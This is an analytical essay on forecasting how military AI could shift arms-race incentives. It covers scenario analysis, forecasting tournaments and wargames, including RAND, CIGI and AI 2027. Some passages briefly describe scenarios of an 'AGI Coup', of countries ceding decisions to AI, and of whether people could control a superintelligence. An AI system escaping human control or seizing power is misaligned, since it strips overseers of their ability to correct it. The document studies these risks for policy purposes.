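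People sometimes want an intended result so much that they do not consider what else their action will do. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest" and distinguished it from ignorance, because the knowledge may be easily available. The managers of the V-22 Osprey, for instance, knew which tests they had skipped to meet their deadline. Competition makes it more tempting not to look for dangers, because an official who finds one may have to delay while the rival carries on.

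It is often hard to tell afterwards which cause produced a result, or whether the result was unexpected. Merton gave the example of a rider who is thrown from his horse and declares that he was simply dismounting. A ministry has the same reason to claim that it planned an awkward result.

### Effects that are in nobody's plans

Some consequences would surprise even a ministry that wanted to know them, because they appear only when several actors' plans interact. Jervis's *From Complex Systems* gives the example of the German submarine campaign of 1917. Germany expected the United States to enter the war, and its submarines sank more British shipping than its planners had thought necessary for victory. Both estimates were sound, but the planners missed how American entry would change the effect of the shortages. The British endured shortages that would otherwise have broken their will, because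 they knew the Americans would rescue them if they held out.

A government can also misjudge a rival by assuming that the rival sees the situation as accurately as it does. Jervis writes that American officials did not expect Japan to attack Pearl Harbor or the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba, because they knew that the United States would defeat both moves. They were right about the outcome, but Japan and the Soviet Union had judged the situation less accurately and acted anyway. In the same way, an analyst who knows that a rival's targeting software is unreliable may wrongly conclude that the rival will not use it.

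Not everyone accepts that interaction is what makes these shifts hard to foresee. A review of Jervis's book *System Effects*, also titled *System Effects*, objects that many of the surprises he describes come from a failure to consider all the causes of people's behaviour. Economists have long known that indirect effects can outweigh a direct effect and reverse the net result, even in a simple linear model. If the reviewer is right, better models would remove much of the surprise.

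The two-state game partly supports the reviewer. Anyone with the table of scores can work out when both states will automate, although neither wants that result. But the scores and each state's trust in the other are guesses, and real rivals also invent moves that are not in the table. Another reviewer of the same book, Page, argues in *System Effects* that when actors keep adapting to each other, theory can predict which kinds of pattern will recur but not the exact pattern. The jamming contest in Ukraine fits his description. An analyst could have predicted that each side would look for ways around the other's jammers, but would have found it much harder to predict that fibre-optic cable would solve the problem at short range and that AI would be used at long range.

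Researchers also have few ways to test such claims before a crisis occurs. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, points out that a good experiment changes one factor and holds the rest constant, which removes the interactions that matter here. Statistical studies are little better, because major wars and nuclear crises are rare. He still thinks scholars can show that an action makes some result more likely on average.

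### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that while a technology is young and easy to steer, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because people have built their equipment and habits around the technology. Collingridge thought competition between firms or states made this worse by narrowing the range of options and dulling the critical judgement of those involved, who put their effort into improving one technology and stop exploring others.

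*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds that it is real but can often be overcome. For example, a new engine may be unfamiliar, but regulators already understand the pollutants it emits. The risks of nuclear power were harder to calculate, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and almost everybody agreed that they needed strict control. The article puts the projected deaths from Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, at about 4,000, whereas pollution from American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

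The article finds that control is slowest and most contentious when scientists have only just discovered how the harm occurs, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. It gives AI as an example of a loosely defined technology. Most of the danger from military AI also comes from how rivals respond to it. But the way this harm occurs is not a new discovery, since generals understood in 1892 that one army's haste forces its neighbour to hurry.

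This suggests that Collingridge's dilemma applies to military AI in a modified form, in which agreement comes late even if knowledge comes early. Nuclear weapons followed that course, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy when the weapons were new, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built arrangements around the weapons that were hard to undo. An early warning about military AI would likewise have to convince rival governments as well as the one that commissioned it.

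### Forecasts that change the result

A warning that does convince people can lead them to act in ways that make it look false. Merton's example was Karl Marx, who predicted that wealth would become concentrated and workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described. Monteiro discusses a similar case from the Cold War, the domino theory, which held that a state that gives way on one issue will look weak and face a string of further challenges. Leaders who believed this made a show of firmness after each concession, which prevented further challenges and made the theory look false.

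Fear of a disaster can prevent it. Jervis compares statesmen to drivers, who slow down on a road they know to be dangerous and let their attention wander on a safe one. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis ended without war partly because both sides believed war was likely if they were careless. But Britain and Germany had been getting on better since 1911, which may have misled them into thinking they could safely use risky tactics in 1914.

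Other forecasts bring about what they predict. Collingridge called one version the "hedging circle" and illustrated it with electricity. To avoid shortages, planners assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so demand grows as forecast.

The same can happen in the two-state game. If the value of being the only fast side (g) is 2.5, each state needs to be 67 per cent sure of its rival before it will hold back. Both are 70 per cent sure, so both hold back. Then a respected institute publishes a forecast that puts the chance of restraint at 60 per cent. If both governments believe it, both automate, and the institute appears to have been right to worry, although restraint would have lasted if it had published nothing.

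Whether a warning prevents or causes the danger it describes probably depends on how its readers can respond. If both sides expect false alarms to become more dangerous, they have a reason to check their alarms, but a side that expects its enemy to automate by 2028 mostly has a reason to automate sooner.

These effects also make it hard to judge forecasters by their results. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten dangers an 80 per cent chance, and eight would happen if no one acted. If governments take her advice and avert four of those eight, only four occur, and she looks badly overconfident. Page notes the opposite temptation, which is to credit wise leaders with foreseeing every disaster that didn't happen.

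### Secrecy and the missing accident

Armed forces usually classify their near misses, so outsiders can learn less from them than from civilian failures. Investigators of the Uber crash could establish what the car had detected, market regulators had the time of every trade on 6 May 2010, and civil aviation learns even from minor failures that hurt nobody. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, but the public did not learn of this until the 1990s. In 1990 an advisory board to the American president completed a secret review of how close the two countries had come to disaster in autumn 1983. It concluded that American intelligence had taken Soviet fears too lightly, but the government did not release the review until 2015.

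Secrecy limits outside criticism as well as access to facts. Genus and Stirling list bureaucratic secrecy among the rules that, in Collingridge's view, stop outsiders from discovering experts' biases. But secrecy is seldom complete. Budgets are partly public, soldiers talk to reporters, and the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed are known in detail because the company went to court. Outsiders can often tell what kind of system an armed force is buying, but they find it much harder to learn how well it works or how many officers still check its output.

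Even if two states were completely open about automating their missile defences, they could go many years without a false alarm serious enough to start a war, leaving no accident to study. If the chance of such an alarm is 1 per cent a year, the chance of twenty years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If automation doubles the annual chance to 2 per cent, that figure only falls to about 67 per cent. Officials could therefore probably report truthfully that two decades had passed without such an alarm, even though the risk had doubled.

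### Turning a shift into questions

Forecasting tournaments avoid arguments about the record by asking only questions that have a clear answer by a fixed date. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Whether incentives have shifted is not such a question, because no single event can settle it. An incentive concerns what an actor would do in various circumstances, including some that never arise.

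A forecaster can only ask about events that a shift would make more likely. For example, a forecaster might draw three questions from the claim that competition is putting armed forces that keep a person in control of drone strikes at a growing disadvantage.

| Question | How the answer could be yes without the shift | How it could be no despite the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine report that most of its drone strikes in December 2027 used automatic guidance in the final approach? | The guidance has become so cheap that every drone includes it | Ukraine stops publishing the figure |
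| Will the US Marines buy at least 1,000 drones in 2027 that can attack after losing their radio link? | A member of Congress wants to help a local factory | Congress passes the budget late |
| Will any army confirm before 2028 that a drone chose and killed a person without an operator's approval? | One unit broke the rules | It happens often, and armies keep it secret |

Each question covers what somebody did but not why. The original claim was about what someone would lose by refusing, and none of the three questions measures that. The thresholds are also arbitrary, since a rise in automatic guidance from 10 to 49 per cent of strikes would count as a no.

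Asking several questions recovers some of what is lost. Suppose an analyst thinks the claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and each question is one and a half times as likely to get a yes if the claim is true as if it is false. One yes raises her estimate to 60 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to 77 per cent. Real answers would not be independent, since a ceasefire in Ukraine could affect all of them, so she would learn less from three yeses.

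Armies and suppliers might also adapt to the questions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies design AI products to fit regulators' categories, which satisfies the rules and moves the harm elsewhere. Paz reasons from general properties of complex systems and does not measure how often this happens. But if governments began to treat a count of "autonomous" drones as a danger sign, a ministry could lower the count by relabeling its drones.

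### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, even on questions with clear answers. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. They expected about 13 per cent in June 2022 and just over 50 per cent in 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best system had reached 50 per cent by June 2022.

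A larger tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. When the institute checked the early results in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists at 8.6 per cent, but AI reached it that July. Participants overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

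AI systems have since improved quickly at forecasting, but in 2025 they were still well behind the professionals on Metaculus. Metaculus titled one report that year "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and the next "Pros Maintain Clear Lead".

On ForecastBench, a separate test, the gap between superforecasters and AI models has since been much smaller. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the models had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

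Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a weakness in that result. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and none had reliably beaten the price, so a forecaster could do very well on those questions by copying it. Forecasters have no market price to copy when they are asked whether rival armies are losing the freedom to hold back.

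Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, so these contests can only rank forecasters against each other. Parity on ForecastBench would show that AI is roughly as good as the best people at the questions in that benchmark, but both may be weak at predicting a change in incentives. AI's more certain benefit is that it can answer thousands of narrow questions cheaply and update the answers every day, which no team of ten professionals could do.

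### Kind, timing and size

Sceptics can reply that people often foresee what kind of change is coming and misjudge only when it will arrive. Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to solve half of the problems, but three years later than it did. Similarly, in military AI, Work asked about machine speed in 2016, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned about nuclear deterrence in 2019. Forecasts can also be wrong about size. The experts who predicted the bombing of cities were right about the kind of attack but overestimated British deaths about tenfold.

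The reply is largely right, but a forecast of the kind of change can be so broad that it is almost bound to come true. "AI will speed up war" would be true if supply offices worked slightly faster or if a nuclear exchange took ten minutes. A useful forecast specifies who will respond to what, and how. Someone who had predicted that better jamming would make human pilots a liability, especially at long range, would have told armies which drones to watch.

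The obstacles also affect the three parts of a forecast, the kind of change, its size and its timing, in different ways. Secrecy mostly hides size and timing, because outsiders can see what an army buys more easily than how the army uses it. Interaction can also make the kind of change hard to foresee, as it did when American help strengthened British resistance in 1917. A forecast that changes behaviour can make all three parts wrong.

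How much this matters depends on the remedy. Knowing the kind of change is enough to justify a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is useful in any year, such as a hotline. A precaution that requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up a weapon, also requires some idea of the size of the change, because a government will want to know what it gets in return. Timing matters most when a remedy has to be adopted by a certain date. Senator Brooke had about a year between the start of his campaign against MIRV tests and the first deployment, so a forecast that was three years late, like the one about mathematics, would have been useless to him.

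## What can scenario analysis show in advance?

Scenario analysis is mainly useful for identifying what kinds of change are possible, and much less useful for estimating their size or timing. Analysts develop several plausible futures to prepare for, without claiming which is most likely. The approach suits structural change because analysts look for conditions that would sustain each other, whereas a forecasting question is about an event.

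Exercises differ in detail, but a full one has five steps:

1. Choose the driving forces, meaning the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. CFG, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios with a list of 25 candidates.
2. Give each force a few possible states, and judge how each state affects the other forces.
3. Keep the combinations whose parts support each other, and discard the rest.
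4. Write out each remaining combination as a story, so that readers can picture it.
5. Name early signs that would show which story had begun.

Teams often do steps 2 and 3 through discussion. A method called cross-impact balance uses scores and a fixed rule instead, which makes the reasoning easier to check.

### Three forces and eight futures

In cross-impact balance, experts score, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one force hinders or supports each state of another. Analysts then add up the scores that act on each state. Ross and Ross (2026) explain in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that a future is consistent if every force is in the state with the highest total, with ties allowed.

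This example has three forces with two states each: the speed advantage (large or small), trust between rivals (low or high) and testing standards (loose or strict). The scores below are made up. The table shows only the push towards low trust and loose testing, because high trust and strict testing get the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| If this holds | Push towards low trust | Push towards loose testing |
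|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage is large | +2 | +2 |
| Speed advantage is small | −1 | −1 |
| Trust is low | | +2 |
| Trust is high | | −2 |
| Testing is loose | +2 | |
| Testing is strict | −1 | |

The speed advantage is assumed to depend only on technology, so nothing in the table affects it, and a consistent future can have a large or small one. Low trust fits if its total is zero or more, and high trust fits if low trust's total is zero or less. The same rule applies to loose and strict testing.

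| Speed advantage | Trust | Testing | Total for low trust | Total for loose testing | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | Loose | +4 | +4 | Yes |
| Large | Low | Strict | +1 | +4 | No |
| Large | High | Loose | +4 | 0 | No |
| Large | High | Strict | +1 | 0 | No |
| Small | Low | Loose | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Small | Low | Strict | −2 | +1 | No |
| Small | High | Loose | +1 | −3 | No |
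| Small | High | Strict | −2 | −3 | Yes |

The analysis leaves three possible futures. Two are easy to guess. One is a race, in which speed brings a large advantage, rivals have little trust in each other, and testing is loose. Another is mutual restraint, in which speed brings little advantage, trust is high, and testing is strict. The third is a leftover race, in which rivals still distrust each other and skip tests even though speed brings them little.

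The scores also show how rivals could enter the race. Suppose they start in mutual restraint and a new technology makes the speed advantage large. The total for low trust rises to +1, so trust falls. Low trust then raises the total for loose testing to +4, so testing loosens and the race begins. If a countermeasure later makes the speed advantage small again, both totals drop only to +1, so trust stays low and testing stays loose. The change is structural because it persists after the speed advantage that caused it has shrunk.

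An early sign of a leftover race would be that armed forces keep waiving tests while their own exercises show little gain from speed. Steckler's finding that faster targeting did not bring strategic success against Iran is limited evidence of this kind. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest another way to choose which signs to watch. They drew causal maps of how small wars could lead to catastrophe as AI improves, and found five variables that appeared on several routes, including shorter decision times, the erosion of norms and how threatened the great powers feel. These are worth watching first, although Kempkey and colleagues did not model how the routes affect each other.

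Real applications are much larger. Ross and Ross used 15 forces with three states each to study Germany's energy transition. That required 1,890 scores and allowed more than 14 million combinations, so they sampled possible paths with repeated random runs. They also altered the scores at random to see which futures remained consistent.

Ross and Ross had a single AI model play all five experts on their panel. This is cheap to run and produces a full transcript, but the experts probably share the model's blind spots. Human panels are usually small, though, and a dominant member can sway the rest. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method does not explicitly model breaks in how the whole system works. It can show a move from restraint to a race under fixed scores, but not an invention that changes the scores.

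### Kilian's map of structural risk

Analysts still have to decide which forces to include. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) offers a framework for this, which sorts structural risks by whether existing pressures or the technology comes first. In "antecedent structural causes", existing pressures shape how people use AI, as when a company releases an untested model because a competitor is close behind. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology changes the structure around it, as when AI makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. These two categories largely match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions about incentives.

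Kilian adds "deleterious feedback loops", in which structure and technology keep driving each other. His example is China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and its armed forces. This increased American distrust and contributed to restrictions on chip sales, which sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. Kilian concedes that sorting these interactions is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, since each one sets off others.

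He sees trust, power and incentives as the drivers behind all three categories, and traces each from individuals and companies up to states and the world. The list is useful for checking whether a set of forces is complete. The small example above includes trust and an incentive (the speed advantage) but omits power, such as whether one rival is strong enough to impose testing standards on the other.

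Kilian also draws a causal loop diagram, in which a plus sign on an arrow means one thing increases another and a minus sign means it decreases it. For example, race dynamics increase the chance of conflict, and disinformation decreases trust in what people read. He marks two reinforcing loops, in which a change feeds back to strengthen itself. One is about information and the other is about unequal power. Trust and testing form such a loop in the small example, because loose testing lowers trust and low trust loosens testing. A fuller diagram would need loops that dampen change, such as commanders' reluctance to use weapons they cannot control.

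The categories, drivers and diagram exist, but Kilian only proposes the next stage, which is to measure the drivers, partly through a risk index, and feed the results into agent-based simulations. In these simulations, each agent represents a person, company or state and follows simple rules, and a computer runs their interactions hundreds or thousands of times. He warns that a model with too many agents loses its usefulness, and notes that there has been very little work of this kind on AI risk.

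A threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, shows what agent-based simulations might add. In an example with ten states, State A automates its defences whatever the others do, B does so once one other state has, C once two have, and so on up to J, which waits for nine. All ten end up automating. If B waits for two states instead of one, only A automates. The states' average caution barely changes, so a survey of attitudes would hardly detect the difference. The result of the one-actor test would also be surprising, because B's restraint prevents the cascade although B looks no more important than the other states.

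### RAND's eight futures

For the RAND paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios of how AGI could affect world politics, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The scenarios vary by whether several actors or a single leader develops AGI and by who gains power as a result.

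| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leader | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for the size of their consequences rather than for their likelihood. They set out the assumptions that would have to hold for each one. This step comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners also look for "signposts" that an assumption is failing.

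Two of the futures directly concern arms competition. In The Corked Bottle, an AI disaster leads the United States and China to sign a treaty limiting AGI, but inspections are patchy and both secretly continue. The treaty slows the competition without removing the reason for it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it is falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues point out that beliefs about AGI's value could drive such a conflict even if those beliefs were wrong. This is the danger of overestimating g in the two-state game.

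The table is less strict than cross-impact balance. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two variables influence each other but fill every cell anyway, so a future's presence in the table is not evidence that its parts would be compatible. Their assumptions are more useful than the table because a reader who doubts, for example, that export controls can hold back a rival's AI can see which futures depend on that claim.

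### Canada's thirty combinations

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day. They included security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the futures the group discussed. These futures vary in how fast AI improves by 2030 (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers lead the field (three). The organisers selected five of the 30 possible combinations.

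The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but kept two futures in which they do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. A strict consistency rule might have discarded the futures that most needed discussing.

One of the five is Precarious Precipice, in which AI keeps improving about as fast as it did between 2022 and 2026 but is still short of AGI in 2030. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind, while one that adopts too much becomes vulnerable to failures and gradually hands over its decisions to AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a country may be unable to stay at the level of adoption it thinks best unless others accept similar limits. Officials who took part therefore heard an emergent change described in advance, including why one government's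 good judgement might not prevent it.

### AI 2027 and its marks

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed, month-by-month story about an American company racing a Chinese one to superintelligence, with two endings, a race and a slowdown. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so the story is closer to a forecast than to scenario analysis in the strict sense, but it is unusually easy to check.

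*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. On measurable predictions, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while scores on a well-known coding test were lower than predicted.

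Progress then sped up. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used estimates from METR, which measures AI abilities. METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI itself. On that measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario.

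These marks mostly concern technology and business, so they do not show whether the story is right about how governments respond. The AI Futures Project, which published the story, had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the real gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months. This miss matters for arms competition because close races are the dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A story can therefore be nearly right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about the structure of the contest.

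### Do scenarios improve decisions?

GO-Science, the British government's science office, published a set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, reports that officials across government have used the earlier set widely, but wide use doesn't show that scenarios improve decisions. Testing that would mean comparing the forecasts or choices of officials who worked through scenarios with those of similar officials who did not. RAND and CIGI designed their exercises to stimulate thinking, not to make that comparison.

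Some evidence suggests that scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various political futures might come about. The experts then gave the futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, although only one could happen. Estimating probabilities in a separate exercise is therefore safer.

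The better argument for scenarios is that they help governments match remedies to conditions. Suppose the rivals in the small example agree on strict testing and keep to it long enough for trust to respond. In the leftover race, the total for low trust falls to −2, so trust recovers and the agreement sustains itself. In the race with a large speed advantage, that total is still +1, so trust stays low and both sides remain under pressure to break the agreement. A government that knew only that competition is dangerous could not tell these cases apart. This benefit is plausible but depends on the scores being roughly right.

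### Vivid stories

People tend to find a detailed story likelier than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given those before it, the whole story has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of coming true.

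*AI 2027* had a similar problem. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to keep readers from treating 2027 as a firm date for AGI. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but thought it more likely than not that it would come later.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that the opposite mistake is just as common. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that "what looks strange is thought improbable" and that planners then ignore it. Conan Doyle's submarine story was vivid, but an admiral still dismissed it. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* before its release and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its details looked "scarily close" to reality. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*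 (2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

The reply gives a strong reason to consider strange futures, but not to believe them. Writing several stories offers some protection that a single story, however careful, does not, because a reader who finds three incompatible futures convincing has reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced.

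### What the designers put in

A more serious objection is that a scenario's results only reflect the assumptions its designers put into it. This applies to the small example, where the lasting shift depends on one opinion about how loose testing affects trust. If loose testing has no effect on trust, so that its score is 0 instead of +2, the leftover race disappears and restraint returns once the speed advantage shrinks.

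Real exercises have the same weakness. CIGI's organisers sent participants a background paper before the workshop, and the published scenarios are adapted from that paper. RAND showed its interviewees draft futures that already included The Corked Bottle. Pavel and colleagues admit that their scenarios may reflect any blind spots of the experts they interviewed, most of whom specialised in AI.

Scenarios can show what follows from beliefs that people already hold, though they cannot supply facts their designers lack. In the example, someone could accept every score without noticing that together they imply a race that outlasts its cause, because no single score describes one. The changed score also shows where more research would help most. A government that wanted to know whether a shift would be reversible could study whether careless testing by one side damages the other's trust.

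A scenario table also makes officials write down possibilities they would rather not consider. In 1914 Churchill rejected the possibility that a civilised navy would sink merchant ships without warning. A scenario team that had to list both "navies obey the rules" and "navies ignore the rules" would at least have worked out how Britain would feed itself in the second case. The generals who understood railway mobilisation did not need this help, because their difficulty was acting on what they knew.

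The writer of a scenario also decides how each rival reacts, so the rivals can only do what the writer has thought of. Wargames try to overcome this by having someone else play the rival.

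## What can wargames show in advance?

In a wargame, the person playing the rival can make a move that the designer never considered, and the other players have to respond. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls a remark by Thomas Schelling, who also ran wargames at RAND, that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. A wargame partly overcomes this limit by dividing the thinking among players who have different goals and must deal with the results of each other's moves. A tabletop exercise is a shorter and simpler kind of wargame in which players mostly talk and a facilitator decides what their actions lead to.

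If two players each have five options on each of four turns, their game can take 25⁴, or 390,625, different courses. Playing it once follows only one of them, as a written scenario does, but in a game the course is set by two opponents trying to outdo each other.

Games also put players under pressure. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political and military games in the 1950s, describes how playing leaders in a nuclear crisis affected analysts long after the game ended. It argues that emotion is central to such decisions, although rational theories of deterrence often leave it out. A general who tells an interviewer that he would wait for confirmation of an attack may act differently in a game when another player's missiles are on the way.

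### A crisis among machines

The game most relevant to speed comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which Wong, Yurchak and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2020. The game was set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the strongest power in East Asia, and all four countries had autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published an account of the moves.

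| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The US and Japan hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China only watches |
| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
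| China starts unrestricted submarine warfare | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The US and Japan send anti-submarine forces | China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft |
| The US and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first people die |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets withdraw with casualties, and China declares victory |

The Americans said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

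Before the game, the designers speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring or even noticing. The sinking of the submarine ended that possibility, and Wong said it "was a different game after that."

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, meaning that the conflict grew because one side deliberately did something without knowing that it crossed a line for the other. But the moves in the game give at least as much reason to blame misunderstanding. The Americans could not interpret the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk because nobody died. A slow machine that gave the same odd advice could have caused much of the same trouble.

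Less expectedly, players switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. In the two-state game, a state automates to be faster than its rival, but these players had a second reason that would remain even if automation made them no faster. The signal did not obviously work, since China hardly reacted to the autonomous missile defences. A software setting is also much harder for a rival to see than a fleet leaving port.

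RAND's analysis also distinguished who makes decisions from who is exposed to fire. Escalation seemed less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese arrangement. China left many decisions to AI while its sailors remained within range. The safer arrangement had a disadvantage, because it let China decide when to escalate. If that happened in real crises, cautious states would have a reason to become less cautious, even if nobody wanted that result.

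This evidence all comes from one game, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation cautioned that wargame results depend on who takes part. The machines were also imaginary, and because neither China nor the United States had deployed such weapons on a large scale in 2020, people had to guess how they would behave. The strange blockade is therefore better evidence of how officials react to an order they cannot explain than of what a military AI would order.

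### Forty-three races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, enough to look for patterns. The games took almost 200 hours in total, and a typical one had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies.

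On each turn, a team writes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the available technologies. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns. Companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and in many games the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on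 safety, they often deceived each other and struggled to build trust.

In the wargames, American companies and political leaders often clashed over the use of AI in autonomous weapons, then settled the matter by agreeing on policy or resources. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published this finding more than a year before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute matched the games in the kind of conflict but only partly in the outcome, since OpenAI reached a deal while the government banned Anthropic's products.

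The evidence for the patterns is weaker than one would expect from 43 games. It consists of what three facilitators remembered, aided by forms they had filled in after only 17 of the games. They also helped to design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had regularly compared notes. Readers therefore cannot turn words such as "often" and "generally" into reliable percentages.

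The players were unusual too. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, but argue that knowledgeable players make the games more realistic. That is probably true of technical details, but people who have read a lot about AI races may also race because they think they are supposed to.

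The rules put competing teams in something like a race to advanced AI, so their racing is not a finding. Their neglect of safety in private is more informative, because no rule required it. The broken agreements fall somewhere in between, because players chose to cheat but the designers had made secret moves available.

### When nobody plays the rival

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and more closely scripted. Players act as senior advisers to the American president, discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Rich Girven, a member of the team, reported in autumn 2025 that it had held 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, and that players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them in total. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run.

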